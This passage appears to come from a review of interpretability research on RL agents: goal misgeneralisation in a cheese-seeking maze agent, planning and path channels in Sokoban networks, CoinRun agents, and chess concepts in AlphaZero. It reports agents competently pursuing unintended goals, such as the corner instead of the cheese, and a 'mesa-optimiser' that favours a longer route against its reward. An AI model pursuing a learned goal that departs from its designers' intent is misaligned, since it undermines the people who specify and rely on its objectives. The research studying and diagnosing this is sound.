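An agent can also fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that coincides with the intended one during training, and keeps pursuing it when the two no longer coincide. The CoinRun agents that missed a relocated coin are one example. Langosco and colleagues produced another by rewarding an agent, shown as a mouse, for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and during training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

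In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined this agent's network to find out which goals it had learned. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. It takes a single image of the whole maze as input and has no memory.

The mouse's behaviour leaves its goal unclear. In training, a mouse that seeks cheese acts much like one that heads for the corner and then picks up any cheese nearby. Moving the cheese separates the two goals but does not explain why a mouse passes the cheese by. It may not detect cheese in an unfamiliar place, or it may detect the cheese and go to the corner anyway.

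### Cheese or corner?

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks, placing the cheese at random in a top-right region that ranged from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 5 by 5 network. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path to each. The decision square is the square where the two paths split.

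The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression using three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes it had not been fitted to. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The table gives the regression's accuracy with one distance left out.

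| Distance left out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Cheese to top-right square, in a straight line | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% |

The third distance's effect is surprising, because walls make the straight-line distance irrelevant to how soon the mouse gets its reward. Mini and colleagues suggest that cheese attracts the mouse more when it is visually close. But the last two distances correlate at 0.89, and leaving out either one lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. In similar regressions on 13 of the networks, straight-line distance from the decision square had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. Mini and colleagues are also more cautious about this distance than about the number of steps.

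The regression shows that the mouse's choice depends on the maze, but not that the mouse has two goals. A mouse that detected cheese less reliably far from the corner could produce the same pattern.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each with a 16 by 16 activation map, for a total of 32,768 activations. Grietzer looked through the maps and noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere, according to an earlier post by the same team, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They identified 11 channels by eye that behaved this way.

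Mini and colleagues used resampling to test whether these channels affect the mouse mainly through the position of the cheese. They put the mouse on the decision square of maze A and recorded its most probable action. Then they ran the network on maze B, which had different walls but cheese in the same place, and saved the activations of the eleven channels. Finally, they ran the network on maze A again, replaced the channels' activations with the saved ones, and let the later layers compute the action. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the action should stay the same. If the cheese in maze B is somewhere else, the mouse should act as if the cheese in maze A had moved there.

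Across 200 mazes, resampling the channels' activations changed the most probable action in 11 per cent of cases when the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, and in 40 per cent when the cheese was in a different place. Even if the channels encoded only the cheese's position, the 40 per cent figure would be below 100, because two cheese positions often require the same first move. The channels seem to carry some other information too, since the action sometimes changed when the cheese was in the same place. Resampling has an advantage over ablation here because it uses only values that the network produces in ordinary mazes.

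A control experiment compared the eleven channels with eleven others chosen at random. It measured the average change in the mouse's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese matters only when the cheese-tracking channels are replaced, as the hypothesis predicts, but the effect is modest. Replacing these channels changed the mouse's behaviour by 0.88 per cent even when the cheese was in the same place, more than replacing random channels did. The team's post acknowledges that the effect is weaker than expected. One possible reason is that the researchers picked channels with an unusually large influence. The average also includes many squares where the mouse has no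 real choice, which could hide large changes at a few important ones.

### Moving the mouse with one activation

If later layers use channel 55 to locate the cheese, a false peak in that channel should draw the mouse to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and let the network compute the rest as usual. The mouse often went towards the corresponding part of the maze instead of the real cheese. The researchers had chosen 5.5 by trying several values on one maze.

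The edit worked best for places near the path to the top-right corner. When the target was farther from that path, the mouse often went to the corner instead. In the comments on their post, one of the researchers guessed, without calculating the rates, that editing all eleven channels would succeed about half the time for targets in the top left of the largest mazes and 14 per cent of the time for targets in the bottom right.

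To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues computed a normalised path probability for each target square:

P = [π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t).

Here t is the number of steps on the direct path from the start to the target, and π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability that the mouse makes the correct move at step i. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a long path does not score lower just because it is long. If a path has three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the score is its cube root, 0.71.

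In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. This difference compounds at every step. If every move on a 20-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the path without a wrong or wasted move about once in 6,000 attempts. At 0.695, it would do so about once in 1,400. The mouse's chance of reaching the target is higher than this because it can also hesitate or turn back and still arrive.

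Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. This is probably right, but some of the difference may arise because the edit changes only one activation per channel, while real cheese changes a whole patch of each map. To separate the two explanations, one could copy the eleven complete maps from a run with cheese on the target square and see how much of the gap remains.

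### Adding and subtracting activations

Mini and colleagues also steered the mouse with steering vectors. A steering vector is the difference between a network's activations on two inputs, which researchers add to or subtract from its activations in later runs. To compute the "cheese vector", they ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. In a layer with two neurons, if the activations are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the vector is (1, 1). In a later run with activations of (2, 4), subtracting the vector gives (1, 3).

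When the mouse is at its starting square, subtracting the vector restores the activations of the maze without cheese. But the researchers computed the vector only once, at that square, and subtracted it wherever the mouse went. At other squares, the result may not match the activations of the maze without cheese.

To make a "top-right vector", they compared a maze with a copy in which an open path reached further into the top-right corner. The table summarises the effects of both vectors at the decision squares of 100 mazes.

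| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No change in cheese-seeking | Much less cheese-seeking |
| Top-right | More corner-seeking | No reduction in corner-seeking |

Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the cheese vector does more than damage the network. Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location. This would explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the mouse can already see the cheese. If so, a vector from one maze should also work in another with the cheese in the same place, and the researchers found that it did when the two positions were within about two squares. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese, though in a few the mouse behaved differently.

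The top-right vector is harder to interpret. Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of going to the corner. But the two mazes used to compute it have different walls, so adding the vector may instead make the network respond as if there were an open path to the corner. In that case, it would change the network's information about the maze rather than its goal.

### Is this a goal?

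One reader of the team's post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might encode a belief about where the cheese is. The reply was that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a target that moves with the cheese. Under this definition, changing the belief also changes the motivation.

A mouse that avoided cheese would also need to track where the cheese is, so a peak that moves with the cheese supports only the claim that channel 55 tracks it, not that the mouse pursues it. The cheese vector, which seems to hide the cheese, mostly supports the same claim. The resampling experiments also show that the mouse's actions depend on the tracked position.

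The single edit is the best evidence that the agent pursues a goal. The mouse moved towards the marked spot in mazes with different walls, where reaching it takes different moves. So the later layers seem to use the position in channel 55 as a destination, and it would be more accurate to say that the channel supplies a goal's target than that it contains the goal.

Channel 55 does not show which goal the mouse is pursuing at a given moment. The mouse sometimes ignores the edited spot, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so a strong activation does not mean the mouse is heading there. Mini and colleagues also did not find a matching set of channels for the corner.

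Redundancy makes a single channel even less informative. Raising one of channel 55's activations could redirect the mouse, but setting the channel to zero only slightly weakened cheese-seeking. The eleven channels are only partly redundant, though. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while channel 42 influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a follow-up on the same network, looked at the last convolutional layer, where many channels seem to stand for directions of movement. A high total activation in channel 121 usually means "go up". Each row of the table covers 1,000 large mazes and includes only decision squares where that total was above 30.

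| Position of the cheese | Mouse most likely goes up | Path to the cheese leads up |
|---|---|---|
| In the training region | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Elsewhere | 95.1% | 39.1% |

In training mazes, channel 121 looks like a reliable sign of the way to the cheese. In unfamiliar mazes, the mouse still goes up when the channel is active, but this more often leads to the corner. Someone who labelled the channel using only training mazes could not have told whether it showed the way to the cheese or the way to the corner.

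Setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40 to 52 per cent. The cheese was in the bottom-right corner of all these mazes, so going up was seldom useful, and weakening any tendency to go up would probably have helped. The experiment is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but it does not show where the preference for the corner comes from. The follow-up proposes that many components each push for an action, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the last layers add up these pushes. If so, there may be no single part of the network that determines which goal the mouse pursues.

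### Other agents with the wrong goal

No one seems to have independently repeated the resampling and editing experiments. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents with other methods and confirmed the pull towards the corner in a few hand-made mazes. When there was no cheese and the way to the corner was left, the mouse went left with a probability of 96 per cent, so it had not simply learned to go up. In the two early layers whose maps they inspected, they found no channel that was active only at the cheese. But they could distinguish the cheese by grouping positions in the first layer by their activations across all channels. In the layer that contains channel 55, the groups were hard to interpret.

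An apparent goal can also come from a simple way of detecting an object. Langosco and colleagues had trained other maze agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a choice between an object with the same colour and one with the same shape. The agents seemed to prefer the colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and traced this preference to the red, green and blue values of the input image. The agents had learned to detect the goal through one of these three, and which one was arbitrary. An agent that relies on the green values, for example, may go to anything with enough green in it, even if it is neither yellow nor a line.

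Testing behaviour much more widely can reveal an agent's stable preferences, though not where they are in the network. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape, or to reach one and then, in a second stage of training, another. They tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object a score for each agent and used the difference between two scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for 89.7 per cent of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, so an agent's latest task is an incomplete guide to its goals. These agents tended to generalise more by shape, unlike the agents that chose by colour, so the maze and the objects evidently affect which feature an agent follows.

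Changes to training can also make the problem less likely. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents in grid worlds were less prone to it when training concentrated on levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible result.

Agents may ignore the intended goal for different internal reasons. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right and skip the coin. They trained two helper networks to decide when an expert should take over. The first received the screen image, and called the expert on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The second received only the output of the agent's second-to-last layer, and called the expert less often with the coin visible (6.1 per cent) than without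 it (13.4 per cent). They infer that the agent does not represent the coin.

But their evidence covers only one late layer. Hilton and colleagues found a coin feature in the third layer of their own CoinRun agent, so this agent may also detect the coin in its early layers and lose the information in later ones. Researchers could check this by training a linear probe on each layer. If the late layers don't represent the coin, editing them to make the agent seek it would be much harder than redirecting the mouse, whose network already represents the position of the cheese.

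*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to separate an agent's beliefs from its goal. It uses probes to decode a language model's internal map of a grid world, then judges the model's moves against that map instead of the real one. A model that walks into a wall may still be pursuing the right goal if its map shows an open path there. But an error in the probe's decoding could make a sensible move look aimless.

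## Do agents hold plans and strategic concepts in their activations?

The maze network's activations marked the place the mouse was heading for. In many games, an agent must also make its moves in the right order, because an early mistake can put the goal out of reach. Researchers have looked for plans in the activations of agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, and for human chess concepts in the activations of AlphaZero.

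### An agent with no planning algorithm

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies usually have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

Some programs, such as MuZero, are designed to plan. MuZero uses a learned model to predict the results of its actions and a search algorithm to compare possible sequences of actions. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced an agent with neither, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). The version in the studies below has three convolutional layers with memory. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one value for every square of the board. The network runs through the three layers three times before every move, and each pass is called a tick.

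DRC agents play Sokoban at least as well as MuZero, and they solve more levels when they are made to wait before moving. This looks like planning, but a good set of rules of thumb that takes several ticks to apply might produce the same behaviour.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent's activations. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

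Linear probes were trained to predict two things about every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The smallest probes receive only the 32 activations at that square, so they have 160 weights (32 × 5) and little capacity to compute the answer rather than read it from the activations.

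The answer for most squares is "never", so Bush and colleagues use macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five answers, instead of accuracy. If 80 per cent of squares are "never", a probe that always answers "never" is 80 per cent accurate, but its F1 score is 0.89 for "never" and 0 for each of the four directions, which gives a macro F1 of 0.18.

For both questions and in all three layers, the probes on the agent's activations scored far higher than baseline probes trained on the raw board at the same square. This baseline is easy to beat, since one square shows little more than whether it contains a wall, a box or a target. Giving both kinds of probe a 3 by 3 patch improved the baseline considerably but hardly changed the results for the agent's activations. The agent therefore seems to store what will happen at a square in the activations for that square.

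Bush and colleagues also repeated the test on copies of the agent saved every million steps during early training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra waiting time only once probes could read its future moves well from the last layer. The two abilities developed together, which suggests that they are related.

### Watching the plan change

Decoding every square at once gives a map of arrows. The arrows usually join up into routes from boxes to targets, though some routes have gaps. In Bush and colleagues' examples, several routes grow at the same time, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In one example, the plan begins with a direct route that would not work and then switches to a longer one.

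To test whether plans improve with time, researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores, averaged over 1,000 episodes, rose with the number of ticks. But these scores measure how well the decoded plan matches what the agent later does, so they would also rise if the agent were settling on a bad plan. The extra levels the agent solves after waiting are better evidence that its plans improve.

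Another common objection to probes is that the agent may not use the information they find. For example, its forecast of where boxes will go might affect only its value estimate and not its moves.

Bush and colleagues answered this objection by editing the forecast. A probe has a weight vector for each answer, and adding the vector for "never" to the activations at a square should make the agent plan to avoid that square. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally takes the short one. They added the "never" vector along the short route at every step, and added the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route until the agent had started along it. Each figure in the table is the share of 200 levels that the agent solved by the long route, averaged over five sets of vectors.

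| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as long as the real ones and sometimes worked, presumably because any large disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it. Their results varied widely. For the agent's path in layer 3, the standard deviation is so large that at least one of the five random sets must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels.

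Even so, the probe vectors did much better on average, and the agent had to complete most of the long route without further directions. This is good evidence that the decoded plan affects behaviour. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it is mainly examples where a bad route disappears.

### Reading the plan from single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the channels and weights of another DRC network and found out how a bad route disappears. They could read the network's plan without probes. Many channels, which they call path channels, each stand for a single direction, and a high activation at a square means that a box there will be pushed that way. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two pushes in different directions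 from the same square.

The three layers have 96 channels in total. Of these, 20 follow the paths of boxes, 10 follow the path of the agent, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Another 8 pick out the next action, 8 mark targets and other objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this division by erasing what chosen channels had stored from earlier computation, while letting the network recompute their activations from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Part of this gap could come from the larger number of path channels, so the researchers also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent.

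They then edited activations to make the agent take a different next action.

| What they edited | Share of attempts that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action | 98.9 to 99.7% |
| Box-path channels | 86.3% |
| Box-path probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-path channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-path probe | 20.7% |

The channels for the next action are close to the output, so their high scores show little about planning. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a "predictive, not causal" representation, because the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This conclusion seems too strong for boxes, where the probe did nearly as well as the channels, though the difference is large for the agent's own path. These figures are not comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, who counted whole levels completed by a chosen route.

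### One path by hand

The weights between path channels show how the network builds a route. In a simplified example, six squares in a row are numbered 0 to 5. The agent is on square 0, a box is on square 1, and the target is square 5. One channel stands for "push right".

The network first marks the squares next to important objects. In the example, it puts a 1 on square 1, where the box is, and on square 4, because a push to the right from there would reach the target. The activations on the six squares are (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0).

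At each update, a forward kernel adds to each square the activation of the square on its left, and a backward kernel adds the activation of the square on its right. Suppose the result is kept between −1 and 1. Squares 0 and 5 also receive a stop signal of −1, which keeps the path from extending past its ends. Square 2 now gets a 1 from the box's side, and square 3 gets a 1 from the target's side. The result is (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0), a complete plan to push the box right four times.

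Now suppose square 3 is a wall whose activation stays at −2, and the path from the box has already reached square 2.

| Update | Square 1 (box) | Square 2 | Square 3 (wall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

At the first update, square 2 becomes 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The backward kernel then carries the negative value to the box, which removes the plan to push right. If the "push down" channel has a positive activation at the box, a plan to push down can replace it.

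The real network spreads this process over many channels and three layers, with separate kernels for turning corners. The turning kernels are weaker than the straight ones, so a path usually turns only when it cannot continue straight. When channels for two directions are active at the same square, they inhibit each other and only the stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed these inhibitory connections in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

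They tested the pruning by making the negative activations positive. In one large level, this made the network plan a route straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change prevented a neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for the short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because those channels also become negative when they lose the competition between directions.

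The explanation also led to a prediction about larger levels. The network had trained on small boards and failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15, where activations faded before the two ends of a path could meet. Multiplying by 1.2 the weights that maintain and extend the paths let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25.

These mechanisms provide much of the evidence for planning that was missing. The extension kernels encode where a push would move a box, and the negative values rule out pushes that cannot work. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal search. As evidence that its goal differs from its reward, they describe a level with two routes to the target, one of 13 squares and one of 7. The reward penalises every step, so the agent should prefer the shorter route. But when the researchers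 started the network with both routes planned to within two squares of the target, it chose the longer one. It chose the shorter one when the longer route had three squares left to plan and the shorter had two.

So the network seems to favour whichever path is easier to complete in its activations. Without such interference, this is usually the shortest path, because the kernels extend all paths at the same rate. One could call this a different goal, or a shortcut that normally serves the original goal well.

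### How complete is the explanation?

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as partial. They cannot explain the 21 unlabelled channels or how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

The labels also fit imperfectly. One test used the current board and the agent's later moves to predict each channel's activations. The predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.66 for box-path channels, 0.51 for agent-path channels and 0.48 for channels that combine directions. The correlation for unlabelled channels was not much lower, at 0.40. These correlations are probably underestimates, since paths that the network considers and rejects never appear in the later moves. When the predictions used only the current board, all the correlations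 were below 0.20.

In four more DRC networks trained to play Sokoban from different random weights, an automatic method found 28 to 36 channels for the paths of boxes and agents, and similar extension kernels. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with no recurrent memory, but nobody has analyzed the weights of those networks in the same detail.

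*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) extends the probes to other recurrent Sokoban networks. It compares four networks with between one and eight layers and nearly identical success rates, following each network's planned path over the first few moves. A shallower network did less planning before its first move but caught up as it played, apparently by continuing its computation from one move to the next.

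In another follow-up, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had studied, but no access to the web or the original findings. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 out of 11 findings. They did best at finding what probes could read and worse at changing the network's behaviour, and they did not discover that the network searches from both ends.

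This is weak evidence as a replication, because Chung worked on both studies and the language models may have been trained on the 2025 paper. Memorization alone was probably not enough to recover the findings, though, since other research systems built on the same kinds of model recovered only 6 to 19 per cent of them.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

The Sokoban researchers chose simple concepts, such as the direction of the next push. Chess players use much less precise concepts, such as king safety. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Its network estimates the value of a position and the probability of each move, and a tree search uses these estimates to examine sequences of moves.

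In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied AlphaZero's network without its search. The network has 20 main layers, each with 256 channels on an 8 by 8 board, or 16,384 activations per layer. They trained linear probes to predict chess concepts from these activations, using positions from human games and a penalty that kept most of the probes' weights at zero. The concepts ranged from simple facts, such as whether a player has both bishops, to the scores that the chess program Stockfish 8 gives for king safety, threats or the whole position.

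For concepts with a numerical value, they measured the probe's success by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c is the true value of the concept in a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. An r² of 0.75 means that the squared error is a quarter of what it would be if the probe always guessed the average.

| Concept | Where probes can read it in the trained network |
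|---|---|
| Stockfish's score for the whole position | r² above 0.75 from about the tenth layer |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate | Increasingly well throughout the network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalance | Best in an early layer, then much worse |
| Number of pawns on the bishop's colour | Poorly in every layer |

The probes had difficulty predicting Stockfish's score from the network's activations for the first 16,000 of a million training steps, and they stopped improving at about 128,000. Many other concepts began to emerge at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results. For many concepts, the probes did better on the activations than on the raw board. The board already contains all the information in a position, so the layers cannot add any, but they can put it in a form that a simple probe can read.

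Some concepts become harder to detect with a linear probe in later layers, so studies of only the last hidden layer, such as the early maps of Atari agents, can miss them. The network may use a count of threats, for example, to compute something else and then discard the count. It may also keep the information in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

McGrath and colleagues also found that material, the worth of the pieces on the board, began to predict the network's value estimate at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, looked at games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results, and his observations agree with them fairly well. He noticed that the version from 16,000 steps misjudged material and that the one from 32,000 underestimated attacks on the king.

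In all 12 extreme errors where the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can leave out such captures because its search will find them, but the activations seem to reflect the capture before it happens.

Probes can detect only the concepts researchers choose to test, so McGrath and colleagues also used matrix factorisation to reduce each layer's channels to 36 factors. One first-layer factor showed diagonal moves of up to three squares, and longer moves appeared in later layers. A convolution can pass information only between neighbouring squares, which helps explain why probes for threats improve with depth. A third-layer factor seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square, a concept the researchers had not listed. Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained.

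None of this shows that AlphaZero uses these concepts, as the researchers acknowledge. They also explain that the usual test, changing one concept while holding the others fixed, is difficult in chess. For example, if a queen shields its king from check, changing the position so that the opponent cannot capture the queen may also change whether the king is in check. Editing the activations avoids this problem but can produce combinations of activations that never occur in play. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), describes "strong correspondences" between human concepts and the network's representations, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

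### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero plays better than any human, so it may also have concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for these with the help of AlphaZero's tree search. For a given position, they compared the sequence of moves it preferred with sequences it considered and rejected. They assumed that some concept is more strongly present along the preferred sequence, and looked for a direction v that satisfies

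minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are a layer's activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected sequences, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, so minimising it favours directions that involve few neurons. As printed, the conditions allow v = 0, so in practice the method must require some minimum difference. If the activations are (3, 1) in the preferred sequence and (1, 1) in the rejected one, and the difference must be at least 1, the method gives v = (0.5, 0). The second neuron gets no weight because its activation is the same in both sequences. Reversing the inequality can find something that AlphaZero avoids.

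They found directions using positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, then filtered those directions twice. The first filter kept only concepts that could be taught to an earlier version of the network. They took a version that rarely chose the right moves in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For the concepts whose results they show, training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less than training on positions showing the concept.

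Second, a concept had to be new. They compared how well they could rebuild its direction from activations in AlphaZero's games and from activations in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Passing this filter shows that a direction is more typical of AlphaZero's games, but humans may still have had the idea. Some of the resulting plans combine familiar ideas in unusual ways.

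In one of them, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop so that Black drives it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square where the grandmaster in the study had wanted to move it immediately. The detour loses no time, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter of Black's king, and in one line this allows White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight.

To check that such directions affect play, Schut and colleagues mixed a concept's direction into the activations:

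z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v.

A larger α replaces more of the original activations z, and β sets the strength of the concept. In puzzles that require a particular strategy, adding the matching direction could make AlphaZero choose a correct move more often. The directions that best identified their concept in new positions also produced the largest improvements. This partly answers the objection to probes, but the puzzles covered strategies that people had already named. The teaching test shows that positions chosen with the new directions help another network, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero relies on those directions.

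Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the new concepts. They attempted a first set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages and numbers of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
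|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

All four grandmasters improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. No comparison group studied random AlphaZero positions, although the researchers did make that comparison for the network they taught. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to expect unnatural-looking moves without grasping any particular concept. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) write more cautiously that the results "suggest" an improvement.

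One concept, playing for space while behind in material, did not seem to transfer. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle, but in the second round considered the correct pawn advance and rejected it because Black could then try to hold on to the extra material.
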